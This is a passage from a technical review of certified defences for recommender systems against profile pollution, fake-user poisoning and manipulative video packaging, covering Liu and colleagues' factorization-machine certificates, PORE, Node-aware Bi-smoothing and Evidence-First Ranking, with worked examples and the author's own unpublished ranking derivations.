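On the Frappe dataset, adding two greedily chosen items to a user's history changed 35.44% of an ordinary factorization machine's predictions, compared with 1.44% for two random items. With three additions, the greedy attack changed 62.71% of predictions on Frappe and 54.25% on Amazon products. A platform that tested only random additions would have badly underestimated its exposure. These figures count changes in both directions, so they don't measure how often the attack turned a "no" into a "yes", the change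 that promotion requires.

Liu and colleagues describe their certificates as tight because the two tests, the bound and the greedy attack, together settle most cases. For models trained with the bound, the tests settled nearly all predictions at small q. As q increased, the undecided share grew, then shrank as the greedy attack began to succeed on every prediction. A high share of settled cases can therefore consist mostly of proven failures, so a tester should ask for the certified share separately. For the ordinary FM on Frappe, the bound certified almost no predictions at q = 4, and the greedy attack changed almost all of them at q = 5.

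### Training with the bound

The bound can also guide training. Liu and colleagues first train an FM normally and then continue with the loss

ln(1 + exp(−y · (f(x) + b(x))))

where y is the correct label and b(x) is the bound on the change in score. Suppose the correct label is −1, the score is −3 and the bound is 4. The ordinary loss is only 0.05. The new loss treats the score as +1 and comes to 1.31, so training keeps lowering the score or shrinking the effects that an attacker could use.

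The table gives each model's average certified q over the test set, with accuracy in brackets. A prediction's certified q is the largest number of added items for which the bound certifies it. The middle row shows an earlier robust FM, trained to withstand continuous noise in its inputs.

| Training | Frappe | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.60 (93.88%) | 1.81 (74.62%) | 1.56 (80.44%) |
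| Continuous noise | 3.87 (92.54%) | 4.51 (73.15%) | 2.41 (78.86%) |
| The certified bound | 5.26 (92.58%) | 7.44 (73.49%) | 3.36 (78.73%) |

Training against continuous noise achieved about half the gain on Amazon and Yelp and 62% of it on Frappe. This noise doesn't correspond to any real click, but it evidently makes the model rely less on a few large effects. The bound can then be used to compare models trained in different ways.

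Most of the gain on Frappe came from preparing for a single addition, which raised the average certified q to 4.46 with an accuracy of 92.82%. Preparing for four raised it to 6.64 and lowered accuracy to 91.58%. On Yelp, preparing for four lowered accuracy by five percentage points. The accuracy loss for the Yelp model in the table is less certain, because the paper also gives that model's accuracy as 77.73%.

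These accuracy losses may be larger than they look. The number of examples in each data set is an exact multiple of three, which would fit two made-up negatives for every real interaction. If so, a model that always predicted "no" would be right 66.7% of the time, and no attack could change its predictions. Training with the bound lost 5% of the ordinary model's advantage over that baseline on Frappe, 12% on Yelp and 14% on Amazon.

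The average also doesn't show how weak the weakest cases are. If half of the predictions were certified for ten additions and half for none, the average would be five, and an attacker would target the second half. The measure also doesn't require a prediction to be correct, so a model can score well with wrong predictions that are hard to change. The share of predictions that are both correct and certified at a chosen q would be more informative.

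### How far this covers promotion

The certificate assumes that someone can add items to a real user's history, an attack known as profile pollution. Zhang and colleagues consider attacks on individual interactions relatively rare in practice, because few attackers have that access. But an accidental click or a shared account changes the input in the same way, so the guarantee has some value even without an attacker.

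The certificate covers only additions. It therefore excludes an attacker who replaces one item with another, since a replacement includes a deletion, and Liu and colleagues leave deletions to future work. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes the budget as a number of flipped entries, which could suggest that the certificate covers deletions too. Extending the certificate to deletions looks feasible, since deleting an item reverses the sign of its own effect and of its interactions with added items. The certificate also doesn't cover a seller's changes to an item's features, such as its brand.

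The certificate also requires the model to stay fixed. If a platform retrains on polluted histories, w and v change, and a certificate for the old model no longer applies. *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function* (Du, 2024) estimates how polluted histories change the trained model and picks the ones with the most influence.

The guarantee holds for strange histories as well as plausible ones. Zhang (2026), in *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, argues that gradient-guided attacks often produce inconsistent histories that modern defences easily detect, and designs an attack that imitates natural behaviour. If a platform reliably blocks certain additions, it can leave them out of the calculation and get a tighter bound, but a detector that catches only most of them doesn't justify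 this.

The main gap is that an unchanged label does not guarantee an unchanged rank. Suppose an attack raises the target's score from −3 to −0.5. The label is still "no", but the target may have overtaken items with scores of −1 and −2. It may also have overtaken nothing, because the added items change the other candidates' scores too.

### A derivation for rankings

Liu and colleagues don't certify rankings, but a ranking certificate follows from their formula. The derivation below is unpublished and has not been tested experimentally.

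The simplest version calculates an upper bound on the target's score and a lower bound on every other item's score when up to q items are added to the user's history. If N other items have lower bounds above the target's upper bound, the target can't enter the top N. *RobustMask* certifies the same property for text search, where the attacker edits one document and the other documents' scores stay the same.

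This version is sound but loose. When an FM ranks candidates for one user, the candidates share the same user, situation and history features. An added item's own weight and its interactions with those features change every candidate's score by the same amount, so they cancel in the difference between two scores. The interactions among the added items, which made the original problem hard, also cancel.

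Let g(t) be the sum of the vectors for the features that belong to candidate t, such as its identifier and brand. Adding the item a to the history raises the target t relative to a rival i by

v(a) · (g(t) − g(i))

The effects of several additions add up, so the most that t can gain on i, written M(t, i), is the sum of the q largest positive values of this expression. If i currently leads t by more than M(t, i), no attack in the set can close the gap. This limit is exact for each rival i, with no relaxation.

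Suppose the rival leads by 1.5 and the attacker can add two of these four items:

| Added item | Effect on the target | Effect on the rival | Gain on the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.5 | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| B | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| C | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| D | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

The gap can shrink by at most 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the rival stays ahead. Separate bounds would let the target rise by 2.5 and the rival fall by 0.3, which would close the gap. These bounds are too loose because the target rises that far only if the attacker adds A and B, which also raise the rival's score.

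If N rivals pass this test, the target stays out of the top N. Many platforms hide items that are already in a user's history, so an attacker could remove a rival from the list by adding it to the history. This can remove at most q rivals, so on these platforms the guarantee requires N + q rivals to pass. The test can fail even when the list is safe, because the worst additions may differ from rival to rival, while the attacker can choose only one set.

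The limits M(t, i) are the same for every user if the platform treats every item in the catalogue as a possible addition. For one target on Frappe, the platform would compute about 17 million gains once, then compare the rivals' current leads for each user with the stored limits. The share of users for whom the test fails is an upper bound on the target's HR@N after any such attack. For each user, the number of rivals that pass also limits how high the target can rank, and therefore its rank-percentile gain.

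Training with the label bound doesn't necessarily widen the leads between items. A platform could instead use the BPR loss and subtract M(t, i) from the clicked item's lead over an unclicked one. The derivation also applies to any recommender that sums the vectors in a history and scores candidates by inner product, unless a neural network processes the sum first.

### Deep models

Few researchers have built on this certificate. Zhang and colleagues cite it as their only example of certifiable training for recommenders, but leave it out of their experiments because it works only for FMs. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues cited just one other certificate for recommenders, PORE, which covers fake users. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023), a certificate for graph models, also follows PORE's approach for recommenders. The smoothing method of Bojchevski and colleagues could cover added clicks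 in any model, but it takes far more computation.

Liu and colleagues leave deep-learning models related to the FM, such as DeepFM, to future work. DeepFM adds a neural network's output to an FM's score. That output isn't a sum over pairs of features, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

One possible route comes from image classification, where *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) verifies neural networks against an attacker who may change a few pixels to any value. The method encloses the network's output between linear functions of the input. The worst case of a linear function is easy to find by adding up the largest single-pixel effects, much as Liu and colleagues do with own effects. If the resulting bound is too loose, the method divides the possible attacks into smaller groups, for instance by fixing one pixel that the attacker changes, and bounds each group separately. It passes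 the smallest groups that remain unsettled to an exact solver.

FocusBranch verified 87.2% of the candidate cases with five changed pixels on fully connected networks, taking 75 seconds on average, while the strongest earlier method verified 42.5%. A 784-pixel image has about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five pixels, and Frappe's catalogue has nearly 4,000 times as many sets of five apps. Each set of apps should be easier to check, because a click can change in only one way. Even at 75 seconds per case, however, certifying one target for a million users would take a single machine more than two years.

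## Certifying a recommendation list against fake users

The certificate for factorization machines covers a fixed model, but fake accounts cause harm when the platform retrains its model. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first recommender with a proof against this kind of attack. It works with any recommendation algorithm that learns from a table of users' ratings, because the proof depends on how the platform selects the training data, not on how the algorithm works.

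### Voting among recommenders trained on random users

PORE draws s different users at random and trains a recommender on their ratings alone. This base recommender picks N′ items for each of those users and none for anyone else. PORE repeats the process with many random samples and counts how often the base recommenders pick each item for each user. Each user's final list contains the N items with the highest counts.

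An item's frequency for a user is the share of all base recommenders that pick it for that user. The total includes base recommenders whose samples left the user out, so frequencies are small. In the MovieLens-1M experiments, with 6,040 users and samples of 500, a given user is in 8.3% of the samples, so no item's frequency can exceed 8.3%.

In a conference talk, Jia and colleagues illustrate PORE with four real users and five items. When a fake user joins, an ordinary recommender changes the third user's top item from item 1 to item 2. PORE instead draws samples of two users and takes a vote across them. The two samples that pair the third user with another real user vote for item 1, and the one that pairs the third user with the fake user votes for item 2, so PORE recommends item 1.

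A fake user affects only the samples that contain it. A sample without fake users could also have come from the original data, so its base recommender makes the same picks whatever ratings the attacker chose. A limit on the number of fake users therefore limits the share of votes the attacker can influence.

### How many listed items survive

For each user, the theorem gives a number r, which Jia and colleagues call the certified intersection size. At least r of the N items that PORE would have listed without an attack stay on the list, whatever ratings up to e fake users submit. This holds even if the fake users rate every item in the catalogue, including new ones.

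The proof assumes the worst about every sample that contains both the user and a fake account, namely that its base recommender picks whatever the attacker wants. Adding fake users also makes the unaffected samples a smaller share of the total, but this shrinks all the original frequencies by the same factor. After dividing by that factor, an item whose original frequency was p has at least p and at most p + σ under attack, where

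σ = (s/n′) · C(n′, s)/C(n, s) − s/n

Here n is the number of real users, n′ is n + e, and C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s users from n. For one fake user on MovieLens-1M, the formula simplifies to

σ = s/(n + 1 − s) − s/n = 500/5,541 − 500/6,040 ≈ 0.0075

One fake user can add about 9% of the highest possible frequency. For ten fake users, σ is 0.113, which exceeds the highest possible frequency, so in the worst case the attacker could rank any single item above any other.

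PORE can still protect part of the list, because each base recommender picks only N′ items. An attacker who wants to replace several items has to divide the affected votes among the replacements. With N′ = 1, the setting in most of the experiments, at least r items survive if the r-th most frequent item on the original list satisfies

p(r) > (P(c) + σ)/c for some c between 1 and N − r + 1

P(c) is the sum of the c lowest frequencies among the N − r + 1 most frequent items outside the list.

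Suppose a user's list of three films has frequencies of 3.5% for A, 2.0% for B and 1.2% for C, and the next films are D with 0.6%, E with 0.4% and F with 0.3%. Three fake users give σ = 2.4%, so D could reach 3.0% and replace C. The attacker would have to lift both D and E above 2.0% to replace B as well. Together they can reach at most 0.6 + 0.4 + 2.4 = 3.4%, an average of 1.7%, so at least one of them stays below B, and two of the three original films are certain to remain. With ten fake users, D, E and F could reach an average of 4.2%, which is enough to replace the whole list.

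The table shows how the guarantee shrinks on MovieLens-1M for lists of ten, with samples of 500 and N′ = 1. The last column is an upper bound derived from the theorem, not an experimental result. It assumes the most favourable case, in which the surviving items share all the votes equally.

| Fake users | Share of a user's samples that contain a fake user | σ | Most listed items that PORE could certify |
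|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.0075 | 10 |
| 2 | 16% | 0.0156 | 9 |
| 3 | 23% | 0.0244 | 8 |
| 5 | 35% | 0.0446 | 7 |
| 10 | 58% | 0.1132 | 4 |

At these settings, PORE can't certify any item for any user once there are 28 fake users, which is less than 0.5% of the number of real ones. Smaller samples let it tolerate more fake users, because each sample is less likely to contain one. Samples of 100 would raise the limit from 27 fake users to 146, but each base recommender would then learn from only a fifth as many users.

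### Estimating the frequencies

Training a recommender on every possible sample of 500 users is infeasible, so Jia and colleagues trained 100,000 base recommenders and estimated the frequencies from their recommendations. The standard Clopper-Pearson method turns each count into a range for the true frequency. PORE uses the low end of the range for items it is meant to keep in the list and the high end for items that could displace them.

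The ranges have to be wide because a single bad estimate could invalidate a guarantee. Jia and colleagues wanted 99.9% confidence that the guarantees for all users were correct at the same time. With 6,040 users and 3,952 films, this limits the chance of error in each estimate to about one in 24 billion. For a film picked by 2,000 of the 100,000 base recommenders, the range runs from about 1.7% to 2.3%. Training more base recommenders narrows the ranges, which strengthens the guarantees.

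Each base recommender is quick to train, and a platform can train many in parallel. But 100,000 samples of 500 users each contain 50 million user histories in total, about as many as 8,300 training runs on the full data would use. For the larger MovieLens-10M data, Jia and colleagues trained only 1,000 base recommenders, on 5,000 users each, because each one took longer to train.

Larger platforms would also need many more base recommenders. If each sample contains 500 of a million users, a given user appears in about one sample in 2,000, so 100,000 base recommenders would provide about 50 votes for that user. Matching the number of votes per user on MovieLens-1M would take about 17 million base recommenders. An algorithm that could also recommend items to users outside its sample might avoid this, but the proof relies on absent users receiving no recommendations, so the theorem would need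 reworking.

The calculation also requires clean data, meaning ratings from real users only, but a platform rarely knows that its data are clean. If the data already contain fake accounts, they are counted as real users. The guarantee then limits only the damage that e additional fake accounts can do, and any damage from the existing ones remains.

As with planted clicks, the argument also works in reverse for fake users already in the data, although Jia and colleagues don't use it this way. Suppose at most ten of a platform's 6,050 current users are fake. If each sample contains 500 users, at most 4.8% of all samples contain both a given real user and a fake one. If an item on that user's list leads the first item below the list by more than 4.8 percentage points, it would have been on the list without the fake users too.

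### Accuracy and certified precision

Splitting the data among so many small recommenders did not ruin the recommendations. The table gives Precision@10 without an attack. Precision@10 is the share of the ten listed films that the user had rated and the experimenters had held out of training. The item-based method recommends films similar to those a user has already rated.

| Data and algorithm | One recommender, all users | PORE |
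|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, item-based | 0.331 | 0.333 |
| MovieLens-100K, BPR | 0.350 | 0.352 |
| MovieLens-1M, item-based | 0.270 | 0.263 |
| MovieLens-1M, BPR | 0.324 | 0.363 |

These results come from samples of 300 and 1,000 users, while most of the certification experiments used 200 and 500. The larger samples give weaker protection when there are many fake users. On MovieLens-1M, increasing the sample from 500 to 1,000 users lowers the maximum number of fake users PORE could cover from 27 to 13. The difference in sample size may not affect accuracy much, since Jia and colleagues found similar precision at different sample sizes.

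The theorem certifies precision under attack when applied to the films held out for each user instead of the original recommendation list. If the theorem guarantees that at least r of these films appear among the ten recommendations, precision for that user can't fall below r/10. The average of these lower bounds over real users is the certified Precision@10.

*Node-aware Bi-smoothing* gives values for PORE on MovieLens-100K, using an item-based recommender:

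| Fake users | Certified Precision@10 | Certified Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.203 | 0.170 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.018 |

Recall is the share of a user's held-out films that appear on the list. The precision of 0.203 without an attack is lower than the 0.333 above mainly because this experiment held out 15% of each user's ratings instead of 25%, which left fewer films to find.

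With three fake users among 943 real ones, PORE guarantees an average of about one relevant film for every two users, when each user is recommended ten films. With ten fake users, it guarantees about one for every seven users. These are lower limits, and a real attack might do far less damage. Jia and colleagues didn't attack PORE itself, so it is unclear how close the limits are to the true worst case.

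When each base recommender picked more than one item (N′ > 1), PORE's guarantee was stronger against a single fake user but disappeared sooner as fake users were added. It disappeared sooner because the attacker then gains several votes from every affected base recommender.

PORE did much better than bagging, a general method that also trains models on random samples and combines their votes. An existing certificate for bagging covers classifiers, which give one answer per input, and Jia and colleagues extended it to recommendation lists. On MovieLens-10M, the extended certificate gave no guarantee against even one fake user.

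The PORE paper attributes the method's advantage to considering several items jointly. In the example with films A to F and three fake users, comparing each listed film separately with D would certify only A, while the joint calculation guarantees one more place on the list.

Another reason may be that bagging's certificate does not account for which users are in each sample. One fake user appears in 8.3% of all samples, and no item's frequency for a real user can exceed 8.3%. If the attacker could use every sample that contains the fake user, no item would be safe. PORE counts only the samples that also contain the real user, which are 0.7% of all samples.

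### Keeping a promoted item off the list

PORE's guarantee covers damage to the list as a whole. If it guarantees that r of N items survive, the other N − r places may go to any items, including promoted ones. An attacker promoting one item needs only one place per list. Even if PORE certified nine of ten items for every user, the same target could take the tenth place in every list, giving it an HR@10 of 1. Certified precision is even less informative about promotion, because most lists already contain several irrelevant films that a target could replace without lowering precision.

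Only r = N guarantees that no new item enters the list. On MovieLens-1M with N′ = 1, r = N is possible against at most one fake user, and only if the ten listed films receive almost equal numbers of votes.

Jia and colleagues leave promotion attacks to future work, where they would like to limit how many real users see the target item. Their bounds already imply such a limit. The following derivation is not in their paper, and nobody has tested it experimentally.

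After dividing by the common factor, the target's frequency under attack is at most its original frequency plus σ. Every other item keeps at least its original frequency. The target therefore stays out of the top N if at least N items satisfy

lower bound on p(i) > upper bound on p(target) + σ

The share of users for whom the test fails is an upper bound on the target's HR@N, as with the ranking test for factorization machines. The test is easier to pass than r = N because the listed items have to beat only the target by σ, not every other item in the catalogue. The platform can also cover several targets by repeating the test for each one with the same base recommenders.

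The best value of N′ is different here. With N′ = 1, the frequencies of all items add up to at most 0.083 for each user, so ten items can't all have frequencies above 0.0156, the value of σ for two fake users. That would require a total above 0.156. With N′ = 10, every item on the final list can appear in all of the user's samples. Raising N′ doesn't help an attacker who promotes a single item, because each base recommender can pick that item only once. A platform worried about promotion should therefore let each base recommender pick at least N items.

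If base recommenders never pick the target item without an attack, ten items must then each appear in about 9% of the user's samples for the guarantee to cover one fake user, 30% to cover three, and 54% to cover five. Estimation error raises these thresholds somewhat, for instance from 30% to 34% with 100,000 base recommenders. No item can meet the threshold for nine or more fake users. Popular films may well meet the threshold for three, but the tenth film on the list could easily fall short for users with unusual tastes.

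Only some known attacks fall within this range. Mao and colleagues used three accounts on MovieLens-1M, few enough that a certificate might be possible for many users. Huang and colleagues used 302. A certificate covering that many accounts would require samples of at most 15 users, and a recommender trained on 15 people's ratings would hardly be useful.

As with randomized ablation, a platform could avoid estimating frequencies by showing each user the list from one base recommender, chosen at random from those that included the user. The target's chance of appearing could then rise by at most 8 percentage points with one fake user and 23 with three, but users would get less consistent recommendations.

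These guarantees don't cover real users whom a seller persuades to rate an item. PORE's theorem assumes that the attacker adds new users and leaves existing ones unchanged. A similar proof could cover persuaded users by counting the samples that contain at least one of them, but the platform would have to assume a maximum number of them.

### Deleting ratings as well as users

PORE assumes an attacker stronger than most real ones. In MovieLens-100K, one fake user could rate all 1,682 films and account for about 1.7% of the ratings, which a platform would easily notice. Jia and colleagues suggest that limiting the number of ratings per fake user, or using knowledge of the base algorithm, could give stronger guarantees.

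*Node-aware Bi-smoothing* adopts the limit on ratings and treats ratings as links in a graph, as LightGCN does with clicks. To make each random copy of the data, it deletes each user and all their ratings with probability p_n, then deletes each remaining rating with probability p_e. It trains a recommender on each copy and combines the results by voting, as PORE does.

A fake user has no effect on a copy if the method deletes either the user or all of the user's ratings. If each of e fake users submits at most k ratings, the probability that none of them affects a copy is

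h = (p_n + (1 − p_n) · p_e^k)^e

If p_n is 0.9, p_e is 0.8 and ten fake users submit one rating each, 82% of the copies are unaffected. With ten ratings each, the share falls to 39%, hardly more than the 35% from deleting users alone. Deleting ratings therefore helps mainly against fake users who submit very few ratings.

The recommender theorem resembles PORE's. At least r of the chosen items stay on the list if the r-th most frequent of them satisfies

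h · p(r) > (P(c) + N′ · (1 − h) · (1 − p₀))/c for some c between 1 and N − r + 1

Here p₀ is the probability that the deletions remove all of the real user's ratings. (1 − h)(1 − p₀) is the share of copies in which both the real user and at least one fake user still have ratings, and the proof assumes that all of those votes go to the attacker. The proof also supports a slightly tighter version with h · P(c) in place of P(c), because the attack removes the same share of original votes from items outside the chosen set.

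The derivation for a single target also carries over. The target stays off the list if N items each have a frequency more than (1 − h)(1 − p₀)/h above the target's. Since no frequency can exceed 1 − p₀, h must be above one half. With the deletion rates above, the test could cover at most 34 fake users with one rating each, seven with ten ratings each, or six with any number of ratings.

In tests on MovieLens-100K with up to ten ratings per fake user, the newer method's certified Precision@10 was 0.081 for three fake users, 0.053 for five and 0.018 for ten. These values are 45%, 39% and 20% higher than PORE's. Its precision without an attack was 0.209, about the same as PORE's. PORE's values also hold for fake users with any number of ratings, so the newer method's somewhat stronger guarantee applies only to a weaker attacker.

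The method's advantage over earlier methods was much larger on other tasks. When classifying papers in a citation network, it certified correct labels for 55% of papers against ten injected papers with up to five links each. Two earlier methods adapted to the task certified none.

The limit of ten ratings is also hard to justify for films. The average real user in MovieLens-100K has rated 106, so a fake user with 30 ratings wouldn't stand out. The fake accounts in Huang and colleagues' attack each rated up to 31 items. A platform could enforce the limit by training on no more than ten ratings from any new account. The guarantee would then hold however many ratings a fake user submitted, but the recommender would learn more slowly about real new users.

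### Later work on certificates for poisoning

*Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) certifies many predictions at once. Ordinary certificates check each prediction separately, as if the attacker could design a new attack for every user. A collective certificate assumes the attacker must use the same attack against all users, which can give a tighter limit on the total damage.

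This idea probably wouldn't improve PORE's limits unless the proof also used knowledge of the base algorithm. PORE allows for a base algorithm that recommends the target to everyone as soon as one fake user enters the sample, so the worst case for one user can also be the worst case for all the others. A real algorithm would rarely behave like that, so a proof for a specific algorithm could be much stronger.

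PORE's proof depends on a version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which identifies the worst possible model by comparing how likely each sample is with and without the attack. According to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), this comparison becomes intractable for more complicated attacks and randomization schemes. The paper's method derives the conditions for a certificate automatically from separate descriptions of the attack and the randomization. It is not designed for recommenders, but its flexibility could help a platform that wants one proof to cover both fake accounts and the altered pictures or text they upload.

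## Capping how much a cover and title can change a score

The certificates described so far assume a limit on what an attacker can do, such as adding three clicks or ten fake accounts. Such a limit makes little sense for a video's cover and title, because a creator can easily replace both completely. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed Evidence-First Ranking (EFR), which lets a creator choose any cover, title and hashtags but limits how much they can change the video's score. The platform sets this limit, γ, in advance.

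### Separating the packaging from the video

EFR splits each upload into packaging and body. The packaging is the cover, any text on it, and the title with its hashtags. The body is 16 frames spread evenly over the video. EFR uses a text detector to find writing in these frames and then blurs it, because a caption burned into the video would otherwise count as part of the body.

A ready-made encoder turns the frames into vectors. EFR averages these vectors, weighting each by its frame's share of the running time, and a small network maps the average to a vector ẑ of length 1. The user's vector h also has length 1, and the body-only score is h · ẑ.

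New videos can be ranked this way because using their packaging made the ranking worse. On MicroLens-100K with the SigLIP encoder, Recall@100 for new videos was 0.170 when the ranker used only the body and 0.113 when it also used the packaging. For established videos, dropping the packaging cut NDCG@10 from 0.0475 to 0.0210. A plausible reason for the difference is that a ranker learns to treat a familiar cover almost as an identifier, which helps only with videos it has trained on.

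Titles and covers can still contain useful information that the frames lack, such as the language of the video. EFR therefore lets them make a small adjustment, called a residual:

z = ẑ + γ · σ · r

Here r is a vector computed from the packaging and rescaled so that its length never exceeds 1. A small network compares the packaging with the frames and outputs the gate σ, a number between 0 and 1. The gate is meant to move toward 0 when they don't match, as when a cooking video has gaming hashtags.

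### The proof

The final score is h · z, so the proof takes two lines:

h · z − h · ẑ = γσ(h · r)

|γσ(h · r)| ≤ γ · ‖h‖ · ‖r‖ ≤ γ

The proof assumes only one thing about the packaging, that r has a length of at most 1, and the rescaling step ensures this for every input. The bound therefore covers discrete edits without anyone having to measure the distance between two titles, count changed words or search through combinations of hashtags. By contrast, *MMCert* (2024) certifies models with several kinds of input by running them on random subsets of each input. As with randomized ablation, this guarantee weakens as the attacker changes more of the input, so it can't cover a completely new title. EFR's bound also holds if an attacker makes the gate open fully, because σ can't exceed 1.

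Suppose a new video has a body-only score of 0.41 for some user, and γ is 0.02. No cover or title can raise the score above 0.43. If 1,480 of the catalogue's 19,738 videos score between 0.41 and 0.43, the cover and title can move the new video up from its body-only rank past at most 7.5% of the catalogue.

The starting point matters because packaging can also lower the score, in this case to 0.39. The scores of two packagings of the same video can therefore differ by up to 0.04, or 2γ, and a creator who replaces the worst possible packaging with the best could pass every video scored between 0.39 and 0.43. The body-only rank is a natural baseline for a new upload, which has no earlier packaging. But the gain from REAP, the search over edits a creator can make, is measured from the original packaging, so a certificate for that gain has to compare the video's rank with its original packaging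 to its rank at a score of 0.43.

The bound is tight for a single user because the score rises by exactly γ when the gate is fully open and r points in the user's direction. It is looser for an audience because each upload has only one r. If two users' vectors are at right angles, packaging can raise one user's score by γ or both scores by 0.71γ each, but not both by γ.

### One list for new and established videos

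The platform's existing ranker still scores established videos, but on a different scale from the body-based model that scores new ones. EFR therefore merges the two groups by percentile. For each user, both models rank the whole catalogue. EFR takes each established video's percentile from the existing ranker and each new video's from the body-based model, then sorts all the videos together. When Wang and colleagues merged standardized scores instead, new videos filled 46% of the top ten places and NDCG@10 fell by 34%.

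The guarantee still holds after the merge because a higher score never gives a new video a worse percentile. No cover and title can therefore lift a new video above the place it would get with the highest permitted score. The number of videos it passes can change slightly, since the merged list takes established videos from one ranking and new ones from the other, so a platform should count places in the merged list.

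### What different caps achieve

The table shows the results on MicroLens-100K with SigLIP. It lists reach (the share of the audience with the video in their top 500) before and after REAP's edit.

| Cap | NDCG@10 | Recall@100, new videos | REAP's gain, in points | Certified gain, in points | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0469 | 0.1133 | 29.2 | – | 1.6% → 12.8% |
| γ = 0 | 0.0454 | 0.1637 | 0 | 0 | unchanged |
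| γ = 0.02 | 0.0451 | 0.1699 | 5.4 | 7.5 | 3.3% → 5.0% |
| γ = 0.05 | 0.0452 | 0.1684 | 10.9 | 16.4 | 2.9% → 6.1% |
| γ = 0.1 | 0.0458 | 0.1556 | 17.4 | 27.7 | 3.0% → 9.2% |
| γ = 0.2 | 0.0465 | 0.1408 | 23.4 | 38.8 | 2.4% → 9.6% |

With γ at 0.02, the attack gains 81% less than on the undefended ranker, recall for new videos is 50% higher, and NDCG@10 is less than 4% lower. The certified gain is only 1.4 times what the strongest attack achieved. Wang and colleagues tested 900 video-audience pairs, and 69% gained more than 20 points without a defence, while none gained more than 12 under EFR.

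The guarantee weakens quickly as γ grows, because many videos have similar scores and a small increase can move a video past many others. At γ = 0.1 the attack gained 17.4 points, slightly more than it did against UAT-MC or strategic training. Wang and colleagues chose 0.1 before they saw any results for EFR. Their headline figures use a different value that they singled out afterwards, although they report the whole range.

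It is also unclear how much the cover and title contribute to recall. Setting γ to 0 removes them from the ranking of new videos, so editing them gains nothing. Raising γ to 0.02 improves recall only from 0.1637 to 0.1699 and brings a certified exposure of 7.5 points. Each setting had three training runs, so a difference this small might not recur in further runs. A platform mainly worried about promotion could reasonably choose γ = 0.

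The certified gain of 7.5 points is an average, and only 31% of the pairs had a certified gain below 5. The average is also a poor guide to what happens at the top of the list, since a rise of 7.5% of the catalogue is enough to take a video from 1,400th place to first. A more useful figure would be the share of users for whom the video could enter the top N at its highest permitted score. This is easy to compute from EFR's bound, but Wang and colleagues don't report it.

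### Other encoders and a second data set

The next table compares the undefended ranker with EFR at γ = 0.02 in four other set-ups.

| Set-up | NDCG@10 | Recall@100, new videos | REAP's gain | Certified gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroLens, SigLIP hybrid | 0.0530 → 0.0506 | 0.134 → 0.171 | 20.5 → 5.4 | 7.5 |
| MicroLens, CLIP | 0.0395 → 0.0371 | 0.115 → 0.163 | 33.8 → 6.7 | 8.6 |
| ShortVideo, SigLIP | 0.0081 → 0.0082 | 0.0352 → 0.0351 | 31.6 → 5.0 | 7.1 |
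| ShortVideo, CLIP | 0.0092 → 0.0094 | 0.0294 → 0.0247 | 31.1 → 5.6 | 7.9 |

On the hybrid ranker, strategic training had a slightly higher NDCG@10 than EFR and a slightly lower attack gain. But its recall for new videos was only 0.128, and it has no certificate.

ShortVideo is a subset of the data collected from a real platform for *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (Shang, 2025). On this subset, EFR did not improve recall for new videos, and with CLIP it lowered recall by 16%. The subset has about four interactions per video, compared with 36 in MicroLens, so the ranker has much less to learn from. Wang and colleagues also used each video's first frame as its cover, so the cover differs less from the body. Random ranking would give a recall of about 0.011, so none of these rankers is strong. The certificate still holds because it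 doesn't depend on the ranker's accuracy.

### Why the attention version certifies so little

Wang and colleagues also built a ranker in which the packaging adjusts how much each frame counts. The packaging can multiply a frame's weight by anything from e^(−B) to e^B, and the weights are then rescaled to sum to 1. The proof bounds one user's score by giving the frames that suit this user the highest weight and the others the lowest, then adding γ for a small residual like EFR's.

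Suppose B is 1 and a video has two frames of equal weight. The frames score 0.6 and 0.2 for Ana, and 0.2 and 0.6 for Ben, so the video scores 0.4 for both. The cover and title that most favour the first frame raise its weight to 88%. Ana's score rises to 0.55 and Ben's falls to 0.25, so their average stays at 0.4. The certificate is computed from each user's worst case separately, so it allows for a score of 0.55 for both, even though no single cover and title could raise both scores that high.

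The proof also lets each frame's weight move independently, while real packaging can produce only some combinations of weights. Together, these two gaps explain why the certified gain of 46 to 50 points was so far above what the attack achieved. The certified gain was at least 36.9 points in all 25 settings tried. EFR also treats users separately, but at γ = 0.02 this can overstate a user's score by at most 0.04, because the packaging can't move the score outside that range.

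### Editing the video itself

EFR's guarantee assumes the body stays the same. Wang and colleagues tested an attacker who keeps REAP's best packaging and splices in footage from a video the target audience likes. Replacing 5% of the timeline raised the score by 3.4 points, and replacing half raised it by 23.9. These figures probably describe the body-only score, since packaging alone gained 5.4 points at γ = 0.02, more than the 5% splice did. EFR's results were close to these figures.

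EFR makes splicing more rewarding. In a separate test, replacing half the footage gained 23.6 points on a body-only ranker and 9.8 on the undefended one. Some of this extra gain is desirable, because a ranker should respond when a video's content really changes. Splicing is also a bigger sacrifice for the creator than changing a caption, since half the video now shows something else.

Stolen footage can't be identified by a ranker from the frames alone. Some platforms check for it separately. According to Meta's *Rewarding Original Creators on Facebook* (2026), Facebook is likely to reduce the reach of reels that stitch clips together without adding anything meaningful, and a protection tool alerts creators when other reels match their own. A platform that uses EFR would depend more on such checks.

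A creator who knows which moments EFR samples may be able to attack it by changing much less footage. Each of the 16 sampled frames counts for a sixteenth of the video, however briefly its picture appears. In a 30-second video with 30 frames per second, replacing the sampled frames would change about half a second of footage. If these inserts survived compression, they could determine the whole body-only score. The splicing tests don't cover this attack. Sampling at random moments would make the attack much harder.

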